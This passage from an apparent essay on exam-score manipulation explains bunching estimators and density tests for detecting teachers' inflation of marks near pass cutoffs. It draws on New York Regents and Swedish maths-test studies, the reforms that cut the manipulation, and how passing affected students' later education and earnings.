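People may also know the rule but misjudge how to respond to it. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) model applicants who weigh losses more heavily than gains, or who give small chances too much weight. Some give up on a change that would have benefited them, and others change more than they need to because they fear rejection. Both errors cause problems for an institution that expects perfectly rational manipulators. If the exam board has raised its pass mark to 70 because it expects everyone on 65 to 69 to raise their scores, then those who do not will fail, although they deserved to pass.

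Finally, the manipulator may lack fine control over the score. Diamond and Persson note that the structure of a question may force a teacher to give 3 extra points or none. Suppose the teacher in the example, with a pass worth 25, can add points only in steps of four, roughly as in New York's English exam. One step costs 16 and two cost 64, so the teacher lifts students who scored 61 to 64 but not a student who scored 60, who would need two steps. The lifted scores become 65, 66, 67 and 68, and the spike at 65 becomes a low hump over four scores.

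Coarse steps also make the audit more effective. With the expected penalty of 0.75Δ², a teacher who adds one step of four points loses 28, more than the pass is worth, so manipulation stops completely. The same audit left 600 cases of manipulation when the teacher could add single points. I suspect this overstates the benefit in practice. Where one essay point moves the result by four, two honest markers will often differ by four, and an auditor would have to tolerate a gap of that size.

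Teachers may also overshoot for reasons other than coarse steps. Diamond and Persson suggest that teachers may add points while marking a script, before they know the total, and end up adding more than they needed. Teachers may also overshoot on purpose to hide the manipulation, which is easiest with students closest to the cutoff. If a pass is worth 25, a teacher can add up to 5 points without ending up worse off. The teacher could therefore give a student on 64 any mark from 65 to 69, but could raise a student on 60 only to 65.

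A teacher who fears a distribution audit would therefore spread the nearest students out above the cutoff. But each mark above 65 adds to the risk from re-marking, and under the size-based penalty the student on 64 can go no higher than 67. Because a case audit gives the teacher a reason to keep manipulated scores near the cutoff and a distribution audit gives a reason to move them away from it, a board that uses both restricts the teacher more than it would with either alone.

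## Measuring manipulation from the shape of a score distribution

Bunching at a pass mark suggests that teachers raised some scores. To work out how many, an auditor has to estimate the *counterfactual distribution*, which is the number of exams that would have received each score without the teachers' help. The auditor estimates it from the parts of the scale that nobody had a reason to manipulate. Chetty and colleagues developed this method for taxable incomes, and Dee and colleagues adapted it to New York's exams.

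### The bunching estimator

Dee and colleagues count the exams at each score, then mark off a window around the cutoff where they do not trust the counts. For the pass mark of 65, the window starts at 60, because the state required schools to re-mark maths and science exams that scored from 60 to 64. It ends at the highest score that a failing exam could reach with one more raw point, which is usually 65 in maths and science and 67 or 68 in English, where scores rise in four-point steps. Most researchers who use the method have no such rules and must judge from the data where manipulation starts.

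The next step is a regression that fits a smooth curve to the counts outside the window:

F(s) = π₀ + π₁s + π₂s² + … + π₆s⁶ + λ(s) + ε(s)

Here F(s) is the number of exams with score s, and the π terms form the smooth curve, a polynomial of degree six. The term λ(s) is zero outside the window. Inside it, each score has its own λ, which absorbs the whole gap between the count and the curve, so these scores don't affect the curve's shape. The term ε(s) is sampling error. The polynomial alone gives the counterfactual count F̂(s) at every score.

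The estimate of manipulation compares the two sets of counts inside the window:

missing mass = sum of F̂(s) − F(s) over the failing scores

excess mass = sum of F(s) − F̂(s) over the passing scores

manipulated exams = ½ × (missing mass + excess mass)

Suppose 25,000 students take a maths exam with a pass mark of 65, and the counts near the cutoff are as follows.

| Score | Fitted curve | Actual count | Difference |
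|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 900 | 800 | −100 |
| 61 | 920 | 740 | −180 |
| 62 | 940 | 650 | −290 |
| 63 | 960 | 560 | −400 |
| 64 | 980 | 450 | −530 |
| 65 | 1,000 | 2,540 | +1,540 |

The missing mass is 1,500 and the excess mass is 1,540, so the estimate is their average, 1,520 manipulated exams. The two sides should be about equal, because each exam a teacher lifts removes one case from below the cutoff and adds one at or above it. Dee and colleagues compared the two sides across their exams, counting shortfalls as negative, and found a slope of −0.99, where perfect agreement would give −1. Individual pairs still differed a good deal (the R-squared was 0.53), which is why the researchers average the two sides.

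A mismatch between the missing mass and the excess suggests that the curve or the window is wrong. If the curve in the example were 5% lower at every score, the missing mass would fall to 1,265 and the excess would rise to 1,590. But a match does not prove the curve is right. A curve with 200 fewer exams below the cutoff and 200 more at it would match just as well, yet give an estimate of 1,320.

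*Total manipulation* is the share of all exams that teachers lifted, which here is 1,520 out of 25,000, or about 6%. *In-range manipulation* is the share among exams that were close enough to lift. The curve puts 4,700 exams between 60 and 64, so teachers lifted about 32% of them. Dee and colleagues also count the cutoff score in the denominator, which gives 27%. In New York, the two figures were about 6% and 44%. Total manipulation is higher wherever many students score near the cutoff, even if the teachers are no more generous, so in-range manipulation is the better measure for comparing schools.

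Dee and colleagues calculate the margin of error by redrawing the regression's errors at random 200 times and measuring how much the estimate varies. This margin accounts for sampling noise but not for the possibility that a sixth-degree polynomial is the wrong curve.

### McCrary's test for a jump

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether people manipulated scores. This is often the case before a *regression discontinuity study*, which estimates the effect of a decision by comparing people just on either side of its cutoff. For example, to find out whether passing an exam raises later earnings, a researcher might compare students who scored 64 with students who scored 65, the pass mark, assuming that they are otherwise alike. If teachers had raised the scores of the students they thought most promising from 64 to 65, the students with 65 might earn more later even if passing had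 no effect.

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, illustrates a test for manipulation with the example of a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give a drug to everyone in room A. If patients find out, some will move to room A and crowd it. The test checks for the same crowding on one side of a cutoff.

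It starts with a histogram of narrow bars, none of which straddles the cutoff. On each side separately, the researcher fits a straight line to the heights of the nearby bars, giving most weight to the closest ones, and reads off the line's height at the cutoff. This gives the density of cases just above the cutoff, f⁺, and just below it, f⁻. The size of the jump is

θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

If the two densities are equal, θ (theta) is 0, and if the upper one is twice the lower, θ is about 0.69. The standard error is approximately

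√[ (24/5) × (1/f⁺ + 1/f⁻) / (n × h) ]

where n is the number of cases and h is the bandwidth, the distance from the cutoff within which bars count. A θ more than about two standard errors from zero is evidence of a jump.

McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. In 16,917 elections to the US House of Representatives, where a narrow win is hard to arrange, θ was −0.06 with a standard error of 0.11, so there was no sign of a jump. In 35,052 roll-call votes inside the House, θ was 0.52 with a standard error of 0.08, which means the density just above 50% was about 68% higher than just below it. This jump could arise without any miscounting, because representatives can trade votes with each other and the bills most likely to reach the floor may be those that leaders expect to pass narrowly.

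Unlike the bunching estimator, the density test doesn't depend on a window or on a curve fitted to the whole scale, but it doesn't show how many cases were manipulated.

Later tests need fewer choices or weaker assumptions. McCrary's requires the researcher to choose both a bar width and a bandwidth, while the version by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma needs no histogram and only one such choice. Firmin (2026), in *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings*, takes an equal number of the nearest cases on each side and measures how far each group reaches:

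T = reach below ÷ (reach below + reach above)

If the 30 nearest cases below the cutoff extend 2 points down and the 30 nearest above it extend 1 point up, T is 2/3, which suggests that cases are twice as dense just above the cutoff as just below it. If density doesn't jump at the cutoff, T should be near 1/2. With 30 cases on each side, a T outside roughly 0.38 to 0.62 is evidence of a jump at the usual 5% level.

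These tests assume a continuous score, but exam marks are usually whole numbers. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) notes that conventional tests can perform poorly on such data. It proposes a test based on the number of cases at the threshold, which follows a known distribution if counts vary smoothly enough from score to score. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) also describes the continuity assumption as hard to defend in most applications. Other tests cover decisions that depend on several scores, such as a pass that requires a minimum in both reading and maths. Both *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) and *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) test for a jump anywhere along the resulting boundary.

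Finding no jump is weak evidence of honesty when the data are thin. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 manipulation tests on data from 36 published regression discontinuity studies. In over 44% of the tests, the data could not rule out a density 50% higher just past the cutoff. Even McCrary's data on House elections are compatible with anything from a drop of about 24% to a rise of about 16% in density at the cutoff.

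Bunching estimates can also be unreliable when numbers are small. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, shows that if a sample contains nobody at the threshold, the usual confidence interval shrinks to the single value zero, no matter how many people in the population respond to the threshold.

### False alarms and missed manipulation

Both methods need enough cases, a cutoff the auditor knows, a score distribution that would otherwise be smooth there, and manipulation that runs mainly in one direction. Scores pile up where teachers believe the cutoff is, so an auditor who looks for a jump only at the official cutoff could miss the manipulation.

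Scores are often distributed less smoothly than student ability. On New York's conversion charts, two raw totals sometimes lead to the same final score. On a June 2004 biology exam, raw totals of 57 and 58 both became 77, and 1,820 students received that score, compared with 915 who received 76 and 917 who received 78. A spike like this at 65, the usual passing score, would have looked like flagrant manipulation. Dee and colleagues correct for it by dividing each count by the number of raw totals that lead to that score, which brings the 1,820 down to 910. On some exams no raw total converts to exactly 65, so the lowest passing score is 66 and the auditor has to move the window.

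Retaking an exam can also cause bunching without manipulation, but Dee and colleagues got nearly identical results in New York with and without retakes.

Rounding is harder to deal with. If markers like round numbers, or taxpayers report round incomes, there will be a spike at a round cutoff even if nobody cares about the decision. Huang models this spike as a fixed share of cases that would sit at the threshold anyway, and subtracts it. This requires knowing the share, and Huang notes that rounding in general needs further assumptions. An auditor could compare the spike at 65 with those at round scores that have no consequences, though this helps only if markers like all round numbers equally.

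New York's second marking of exams between 60 and 64 might also have caused a false alarm. If the second markers had honestly corrected errors in both directions, some scores of 62 would have become 66 and others 58, emptying the range and piling up scores on both sides of it. Dee and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. Around the other cutoff, 55, principals could choose to have exams marked again in a range starting at 50, and the distribution was smooth just below 50. In maths and science, almost all the extra exams scored exactly 55 or 65, and honest corrections would not be expected to cluster at those scores.

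Both methods can miss manipulation that moves scores in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers marking a test that decides who must attend summer school, which would help half the students and harm the other half. The teachers know which students it would help, so they fail some who just passed and would benefit, and pass an equal number who just failed and would be harmed. If they move 300 scores from 65 to 64 and 300 from 64 to 65, they have manipulated 600 scores without changing the number of students at either score. A later study of the school would wrongly conclude that summer school works, because the teachers had picked the students it suited.

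A density test can also cast doubt on a sound study. If teachers give extra points to randomly chosen students who just failed, the density jumps, but the study is still sound because the students on the two sides remain comparable. Researchers therefore need a further assumption about how people manipulate before they can learn much about a study's validity from a density test. Ishihara and Sawada (2020) formally state such an assumption in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*.

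### Which scores the teachers changed

In the worked example, 2,540 exams have a score of 65, and teachers raised about 1,540 of them to that score. An exam drawn at random from the 2,540 has about a 61% chance of having been raised. The distribution doesn't show which exams were raised, so an exam board could not fairly fail any particular student on this evidence. It would have to reread the scripts, and even then marking noise would often hide a one-point change.

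A score distribution can still narrow the search to groups that are large enough. Dee and colleagues estimate manipulation for individual high schools and for subjects within them. Many schools are too small for their own curve, so the researchers sort schools into five groups by average score and fit one curve per group and subject. They leave out any exam sitting where a school had fewer than ten students in the range. Diamond and Persson could not get reliable estimates for single schools in Sweden, so they pooled schools by county.

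Like any distribution audit, the estimator misses leniency that is spread evenly over the scale. Dee and colleagues therefore say that, where such leniency exists, their figure measures the *additional* manipulation around the cutoff.

### The dispute over the fitted curve

The bunching estimator's estimate of the amount of manipulation depends on the curve inside the window, where there are no trustworthy data. Economists have debated this problem mainly in research on income tax. When the tax rate rises at a certain income, a cluster of people report exactly that income. Researchers use the size of the cluster to estimate an *elasticity*, which measures how strongly income responds to the share of each extra dollar that people keep. But a large cluster could mean that taxpayers are very responsive, or that many of them would have earned about that much anyway.

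*On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2021) proves that bunching carries no information about the size of the elasticity without some restriction on people's underlying preferences. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) shows how much the estimate can depend on the assumptions used. For self-employed married taxpayers in the United States, an older method that assumes a straight line across the gap gives an elasticity of 0.77. A weaker assumption about the slope gives only a lower bound, of 0.48, and a third method gives 0.55. By one standard calculation, the best top tax rate would be 37% with an elasticity of 0.77 and 48% with an elasticity of 0.48. The paper also gives an example in which the polynomial method gets the wrong answer even though the polynomial fits the visible data perfectly.

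Goff (2022) argues in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* that a cluster is compelling evidence of *some* response if the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. But the size of the response depends on extrapolation, so Goff reports a range instead of a single number. Song (2024) keeps the polynomial method but fixes several weaknesses in how researchers use it, and gets substantially different results from the same tax data.

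The criticism applies less to exam marking. A higher tax rate changes the behaviour, and so the incomes, of everyone above the threshold, whereas teachers have no reason to change a score of 80. The auditor therefore has to interpolate the exam curve only across a short range of scores, with mostly unmanipulated counts on both sides. The auditor also wants to know how many scores were changed, which is easier to estimate than how strongly people respond to a tax rate.

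Even across a short gap, the honest distribution could have an unusual shape. Diamond and Persson accept that, without some restriction on shape, any bunching could be honest. They therefore assume that the honest distribution is *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of the counts never curves upwards. Such a distribution, like the bell curve, has a single peak. Their program then tries every possible width for the manipulable range, including zero, and keeps the one that best predicts data held back from the fit, so nobody has to choose the range by eye. The log-concave assumption could be wrong for an exam taken by two very different groups of students, because their combined scores might have two peaks. Diamond and Persson also force the missing and excess mass to be equal, so they cannot use a mismatch as a warning.

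Dee and colleagues chose their sixth-degree polynomial with a standard criterion that balances closeness of fit against the number of terms. The criterion improved up to degree six and worsened at seven, and small changes of degree made little difference to their results. They also widened the window by one score on either side and found no significant manipulation at the added scores. The main finding is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of curve, though all the curves could share an error that these checks would miss.

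Density tests depend on the analyst's choices too. For the House elections, McCrary's automatic rule gave a bandwidth of 0.13, but he judged that this smoothed the data too much and used 0.02. He recommends choosing by eye, with the automatic rule as a guide, and reporting how far the choice departs from it. Firmin's test relies on weaker assumptions, but the analyst must still choose how many cases to use. In one especially difficult simulation with no jump, the rule of thumb for that choice led to false alarms 61.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

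Better evidence comes from a distribution that people had no chance to manipulate, such as incomes before a tax threshold existed. Goff examined 27 published bunching papers and found that two thirds showed such a comparison. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) builds policy changes and a comparison group into the estimate of the counterfactual. For exams, the natural comparison is the same test marked by people who don't know the students, which New York provided when it moved marking out of students' own schools.

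## What exam records in New York and Sweden show

New York's Regents exams are end-of-course tests for high-school students. In the years Dee and colleagues studied, students had to pass five core exams to graduate: English, maths, science, US history and global history. At first, scoring at least 55 on all five earned the lowest diploma, and scoring at least 65 earned a more prestigious one. The state then phased out the lower option for most students, who by 2010 needed at least 65 on each exam to graduate. An Advanced Regents diploma also required at least 65 on further exams in maths, science and a foreign language.

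The stakes of New York's Regents exams are about to fall. Starting in the 2027–28 school year, students will not have to pass the exams to graduate, although most must still take them in four subjects, according to Heyward (*NY students will still have to take Regents exams*, 2026). The state board's final vote is due in June 2027, according to the Post Journal (*New Role For Regents*, 2026). The state is also moving to a single diploma (King, *New York scraps Regents exam requirement for Class of 2028 and beyond*, 2026).

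During most of the study period, teachers at the student's school marked the exams. Two of them independently rated each essay from 1 to 4, and a third read it if their ratings differed by more than a point. Double marking guards against one careless reader, but all the readers worked at a school where staff knew the student.

Dee and colleagues analysed 1,629,910 core exams that 514,632 New York City students took from 2004 to 2010. They estimated from the bunching of scores that teachers had raised 44% of the scores in the manipulable range to a cutoff. These made up 5.7% of all exams, or about 93,000.

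Manipulation was widespread among schools, and no sizeable group of them had an estimate near zero. The rate varied widely, with teachers raising 24% of the scores in range at the 10th percentile of schools and 56% at the 90th. An early version of the research found similar manipulation statewide, affecting 3 to 5% of exams.

### Where the extra scores landed

In maths and science, markers can give partial credit one point at a time, so nearly all the extra scores were exactly at the cutoff of 65. In English, essay marks change the score in four-point steps, which spread the extra scores from 65 to 68. A script scoring 60 needed two steps to pass, and teachers seem to have been reluctant to go that far, as one would expect if adding points gets harder each time. The history exams combine short questions with essays, and their scores show both patterns, with a peak at exactly 65 and a smaller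 surplus up to 68.

The June 2001 chemistry exam had only multiple-choice questions. The number of students at each score still jumped at 55 and 65, though less than on similar exams. A marker cannot read a multiple-choice answer generously, so some teachers probably changed or filled in answers.

Students in grades three to eight in the city also take maths and English tests with important cutoffs, but the state marks those tests centrally. The distribution of their scores is smooth around the cutoffs, so high stakes were not enough to produce bunching where the markers had no connection with the students.

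### Re-marking only the near-fails

A possible innocent explanation is that the state required schools to re-mark maths and science exams with scores from 60 to 64, but did not require them to re-mark exams that had just passed.

Suppose a candidate's true score, the average that many unbiased markers would give, is 63. Marking error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, so about two thirds of marks fall within 3 points of the true score. Marks are rounded to whole numbers, so the candidate reaches the pass mark of 65 if the unrounded mark is at least 64.5, which happens 31% of the time.

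If the school re-marks every script with a first mark of 60 to 64 and keeps the better mark, this candidate's script has a 57% chance of being re-marked. An independent second marker then has the same 31% chance of giving it a pass.

chance of passing = 0.31 + 0.57 × 0.31 ≈ 0.48

The candidate's chance has risen from 31% to about 48%, although both markers were honest and nobody meant to help. The same calculation for other true scores gives these results.

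| True score | Passes with one marking | Passes if the school re-marks 60 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7% | 10% |
| 63 | 31% | 48% |
| 65 | 57% | 79% |
| 67 | 80% | 95% |

The rule passes many deserving candidates who would otherwise have failed, but it also passes more of those who didn't deserve to. These figures would be the same if the second mark stood instead of the better of the two, because the first mark was a fail and the candidate passes under either rule only if the second mark is a pass. The bias arises because the school looks for mistakes only among the fails.

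Dee and colleagues give several reasons why honest re-marking cannot explain New York's scores. One is that the distribution is smooth just below 50, but this is weak evidence about schools that kept the higher mark, since they would never have lowered a student's score.

The position of the extra scores is stronger evidence of manipulation, because honest second marks would often overshoot the cutoff of 65. For a candidate with a true score of 63, only about a third of the passing second marks would be exactly 65, and more than a fifth would be 68 or higher. New York's maths and science scores showed hardly any of this overshooting.

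The English exam results support the same conclusion. Honest corrections would have raised some scripts from 60 to 64, partly refilling the gap at 64 and making it smaller than the gaps at 61 to 63, but it was, if anything, larger.

The share of near-fails raised to a pass is also hard to explain by honest re-marking. An honest second mark is about as likely to be lower than the first as higher, so re-marking once should raise fewer than half of near-fails to a pass. In June 2010, the estimated share around the 65 cutoff was 62% in one group of schools and 73% in another.

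### Two reforms

New York had evidence of generous marking years before it acted. Chalkbeat's *Oversight of Regents scoring has serious flaws, state audit finds* (2009) describes reviews in which teachers and state officials re-marked a random selection of exams. According to a summary of *State Education Department*, the New York State Comptroller's audit of this process, the reviews had found significant inaccuracies that tended to inflate scores. The education department had done little to correct them and did not follow up with schools that failed to send in their exams.

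In one review of exams from June 2005, the state's re-markers scored 80% of the scripts lower than the school had. For 34%, the difference was substantial, up to 10 points. These figures are far above the 6% in the bunching estimate. The re-markers may have been unusually strict, but the gap could also arise if teachers were lenient at every score, which a distribution audit cannot detect.

In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* published their own analyses of the score distribution. In May, the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring exams just below the cutoffs. For the June exams, it told markers in every subject not to re-score open-ended questions once they had been rated, whatever the final score. In October, the state announced that from January 2013 teachers could no longer mark their own students' exams. In June 2012, New York City tried this early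 by sending exams from 164 of its 330 high schools to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them.

Dee and colleagues estimated the share of in-range scores that teachers raised to 65 in each year's June exams.

| June exams | Rules in force | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Re-scoring allowed, own school marks | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | No re-scoring, own school marks | 17.2% | 13.0% |
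| 2012 | No re-scoring, central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | No re-scoring, central marking everywhere | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The 2010 figures are higher than the 44% average for the whole period because they cover only the 65 cutoff, which had become more important for graduation.

Manipulation fell by about 80% in 2011. The ban on re-scoring is a plausible cause, since markers who knew a student's total were no longer allowed to go back and re-score an essay. But the ban applied to every school at once, a few months after the newspaper stories, and some teachers may have become more careful. The 13 to 17% that remained cannot have come from permitted re-scoring.

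The pilot gives cleaner evidence about central marking because only half the schools switched to it at first. Manipulation vanished in those schools in 2012 but barely changed in the others until they switched too. City officials did not target particular schools for the pilot, and the two groups had similar test results beforehand. Dee and colleagues acknowledge that these data cannot show whether central marking would have worked without the earlier ban.

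### Why teachers did it

Teachers raised 60% of in-range scores in 2001 and 2002, compared with 42% from 2008 to 2010. Manipulation was therefore more common before New York's high schools were judged on Regents results, which began in 2002–03 under the federal No Child Left Behind law, and before the city introduced its own letter grades for schools, from A to F. Pressure to protect schools under these systems does not seem to explain why teachers raised scores.

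Schools under more pressure did not manipulate scores much more. The manipulation rate was 44% both in schools that had missed their federal target the year before and in schools that had met it. It was 43% in schools the city had graded D or F and 42% in those it had graded A or B.

Financial incentives do not explain why teachers raised scores. In a randomised experiment, the city offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Teachers there raised 41% of in-range scores, slightly less than the 44% in schools without the offer. A wish to help students graduate cannot be the whole explanation either, because teachers also raised 37% of in-range scores on optional exams in chemistry, physics and advanced maths, which nobody needed for a basic diploma.

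Who marked the exams mattered much more. Dee and colleagues compared manipulation in each school and subject from 2004 to 2006 with manipulation from 2007 to 2009. A gap of 10 percentage points between two departments' manipulation rates in the earlier period would shrink to about 9 points in the later one if all the teachers stayed, but to less than 1 point if they all left. Within schools, manipulation was also much more closely correlated between the two history exams, which the same teachers probably marked, than between most other pairs of subjects.

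Dee and colleagues infer "altruism" from this evidence, meaning a wish to spare students the consequences of barely failing, such as retaking the exam. They also describe manipulation as a cultural norm among the city's high schools. They infer altruism mainly by ruling out other motives. They had no records showing which teacher marked which exam, and a teacher who follows a department's habits may not feel much sympathy for any particular student. Still, explanations based on bonuses or school ratings fit the evidence poorly.

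### What a pass did for New York students

The reforms also let Dee and colleagues estimate how manipulation affected students. They could not tell which students had received extra points, so they compared the outcomes of everyone who scored in the range around 65 before the reforms with those of everyone who did so afterwards. A maths student whose score a teacher raises from 62 to 65 stays within the range of 60 to 65, so the group should contain similar students in both periods. They then subtracted the change in outcomes among students who scored above the range. This *difference-in-differences* design assumes that, without the reforms, both groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount.

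After the reforms, students in the range were 27.2 percentage points less likely to pass at the first attempt and 4.6 points less likely to graduate from high school. Dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of each lost pass on graduation. By the paper's full calculation, a pass obtained through manipulation raised a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 points. Before the reforms, about 79% of all students in the sample graduated.

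A pass also reduced the chance of taking the courses for an Advanced Regents diploma by 9.8 percentage points. With a standard error of 5.1, the estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The proposed explanation is that students who fail have to study the material again, and some then know enough to go further. Retaking did raise some students' scores well above a pass. The reduction came mainly from maths, where later courses depend on introductory algebra.

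Dee and colleagues estimate that, of the students who failed because manipulation had stopped, about half retook and passed the exam within two years and graduated with an ordinary Regents diploma. About 23% never passed, but would not have graduated even with a passing score. About 17% lost a diploma they would otherwise have received, and about 10% went on to take the advanced courses. Manipulation had allowed about 1,000 more students across the city to graduate each year.

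### Sweden and the "bad test day"

Swedish students took a national maths test in February of ninth grade, the last year before high school. Diamond and Persson studied everyone who took it from 2004 to 2010. Teachers at the student's school marked the test, which had cutoffs for a Pass and for a Pass with Distinction. In June, the teacher awarded a final maths grade based on the test result, homework and class tests. Students needed a final grade of at least Pass to enter an ordinary high-school programme.

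Scores bunched above both cutoffs. In some counties and years there was almost no manipulation, while in others teachers raised the scores of students who were up to seven or eight points short (the paper gives both figures). Seven points was about a tenth of the total available, so some of these increases were substantial. Diamond and Persson note that Swedish schools had a reason to encourage leniency, because they competed for pupils and newspapers ranked them by average grades, but they did not test whether this competition caused the manipulation.

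The researchers could tell what kinds of students teachers favoured, even though no record identified the individuals. If teachers mostly raise the scores of students who are good at English, for example, such students will be unusually scarce just below the cutoff and unusually common just above it. The researchers could use the size of that imbalance to work out the average characteristics of the students whose scores were raised.

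The lifted students had done better on other tests. At the lower cutoff, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to have passed the national English test than the average student whose score was close enough to be lifted. At the higher cutoff, they were 33 percentage points more likely to have earned a high grade in English. Results in Swedish showed the same pattern. Students took both language tests before the maths test, so the maths result could not have affected them. Diamond and Persson conclude that teachers helped students who had had "a bad test day".

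Boys and girls were equally likely to receive help, and so were students from immigrant and non-immigrant families. Having a parent at home, who might have had more time to lobby the school, made no difference. But students lifted over the lower cutoff came from households with 3.9% higher incomes. Diamond and Persson suggest that this may only reflect these students' better earlier results, but the help still went disproportionately to slightly richer families.

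At the lower cutoff, students who received a higher final maths grade because of manipulation were 20 percentage points more likely to finish high school on time and 12 percentage points more likely to start college. By age 23, they had completed a third of a year more education and earned about a fifth more. At the higher cutoff, students gained about half a year of education and also earned more. The income estimates are tentative because many people are still studying at 23, and only the two oldest groups of students had reached that age.

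These effects come from a better final grade, not a better test grade. Near the lower cutoff, lifting a student's test grade to a Pass raised the chance of a passing final grade by only 35 percentage points, since teachers also considered other work. Lifting the test grade therefore raised the chance of finishing high school by about 0.35 × 20, or 7 points. That is a fairer figure to compare with the 16.7 points in New York, where the exam result counted directly towards the diploma.

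Extra marks don't improve a student's maths, so the gains must come from the effects of the higher grade. Some gains are automatic, since a Pass lets a student go on to high school. But at the higher cutoff, a better maths grade raised a student's overall grade total by 21 points, only 5 of which came from the maths grade itself. Diamond and Persson suggest that a good result encouraged students to work harder or led other teachers to mark them more generously, but they cannot separate the two explanations.

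### The argument over how to measure the effects

Diamond and Persson criticise the New York method for estimating these later effects. They argue that outcomes near the cutoff were already changing before the reforms, which makes it hard to know what would have happened without the reforms. They also object to comparing schools with high and low manipulation, because manipulation appeared to affect students' race in those comparisons. That is impossible, so the schools must have differed in other ways.

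The critics were responding to a 2016 draft. The version published in 2019 leaves out the comparison between schools, which Dee and colleagues say relied on much stronger assumptions. It still relies on the reforms, but allows each band of scores to follow its own trend. The graduation gap between students near the cutoff and those above it was fairly stable from 2004 to 2010, then widened by almost 4 percentage points in one year. This answers the critics' first complaint reasonably well for graduation, but less convincingly for advanced courses, where a slight upward trend had begun before 2011.

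The Swedish method does not rely on a policy reform. Diamond and Persson plot an outcome, such as the share of students who finish high school, against the test score. As in the bunching estimator, they fit a curve to the data outside the manipulable range and use it to predict the outcome inside. They then compare all the students in the range with this prediction, which avoids the bias that would come from teachers choosing whose scores to raise.

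Suppose the curve predicts that 80% of the students around the lower cutoff will finish high school, but 81.1% do. Manipulation raised final grades in that range by an average of 0.055 of a grade step, equivalent to raising about one student in 18 by one step. If those students account for the whole difference, manipulation increased their chance of finishing by an average of 1.1 ÷ 0.055, or 20 percentage points.

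The division also magnifies errors in the curve's prediction, so an error of half a percentage point would put the estimated effect off by about 9 points. Diamond and Persson checked for this by applying their method to the earlier English and Swedish tests, where the true effect had to be zero, and found no effect. This is a good check, but a curve that fits earlier test results well can still be slightly wrong for income or college.

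The two methods have different weaknesses, but both find that raising students' scores past the lower cutoff helped them finish high school. The estimates for more advanced students disagree, but the school systems also differed. In New York, failing algebra could force a student to learn it properly, whereas a Swedish student just below the higher cutoff had already passed and only received a less encouraging grade.

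### Correcting errors or creating them

Whether a lift corrects an error depends partly on what the teacher knows. Suppose marks have the same standard deviation of 3 as before, true scores are spread evenly around the cutoff of 65, and the teacher knows only the mark. A student with a mark of 64 has a 37% chance of a true score of 65 or more, and a student with a mark of 60 has a 5% chance. Lifting every mark between 60 and 64 to the cutoff would correct an error less than a fifth of the time.

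Knowledge of the student can change this. Suppose a student has a mark of 63, but other work suggests a true score of about 70, give or take 4 points. Combining the two gives a 59% chance that the student deserves to pass. If the other work suggests 60 instead, the chance is only 10%. A teacher who raises the first student's mark but not the second's will make more correct decisions than one who relies on raw marks alone, and the Swedish teachers seem to have done roughly this.

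In New York too, there is some sign that teachers used what they knew about students beyond the exam. Within the same school, they were more likely to raise the scores of well-behaved students, which Dee and colleagues take as evidence of this. But good behaviour is weak evidence of a better grasp of maths, and such judgements can be unfair. Teachers raised 46.7% of in-range scores for white and Asian students and 43.2% for Black and Hispanic students. Part of that gap arose within schools, and part arose because the students attended different schools. Black and Hispanic students still had more scores raised overall, because more of them scored near a cutoff.

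Even a well-informed teacher corrects only the errors that lower a score. A student whose other work suggests 60 may score 66 on a good day, and neither country's records suggest that teachers took the extra points away. In the notation used earlier, the teacher adds bias φ to cancel bad luck ξ but leaves good luck alone. This raises average scores, and students who had neither good nor bad luck now compete with lucky students who keep their extra points and unlucky students whose lost points were restored.

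The exam also loses some of its value as a separate check on the teacher's opinion. This matters especially in Sweden, where the final grade already took account of classwork, so a teacher who raised a test score because of good classwork counted the classwork twice.

The Swedish students whose grades were raised may have done well later because the higher grade gave them opportunities and encouragement, so their success does not prove that they deserved the higher grade. An equally able student whose grade was not raised would have missed those advantages. The benefits also depended on where students lived, since some counties were far more lenient than others. Diamond and Persson add that a generous teacher may help a student, but if many teachers are generous, grades rise everywhere and may come to mean less.

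Research elsewhere gives mixed results. Dee and colleagues cite a Romanian study in which cameras in exam rooms reduced fraud but also reduced poor students' access to college. They also cite an American study in which students from middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out of high school. Diamond and Persson warn that the American students whose answers teachers changed may have differed from the others to begin with, as did the Swedish students whose scores teachers raised.

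## Whether small nudges are harder to detect than large shifts

A hypothetical exam can show how well each kind of audit detects nudges and large shifts. Suppose 10,000 candidates take it and the pass mark is 65. Their honest scores are whole numbers that follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 12, so about 1,326 candidates score from 60 to 64. Teachers raise 40% of these candidates, about 530 people, to exactly 65, an average gain of 2.9 points each.

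An auditor might start with the mean score, which rises by only 0.15. The mean would typically vary by 0.12 (its standard error) depending on which candidates happened to sit the exam, so this rise gives no cause for suspicion.

The pass rate rises from 67.7% to 73.0%, or by about 11 standard errors. Chance can't explain a rise that large, but better teaching might. That explanation looks weaker when the auditor also checks the mean. If better teaching had raised every score equally, producing this many extra passes would have raised the mean by about 1.8 points, twelve times the actual increase. Teachers could still have produced this mismatch honestly by coaching only the students near the pass mark.

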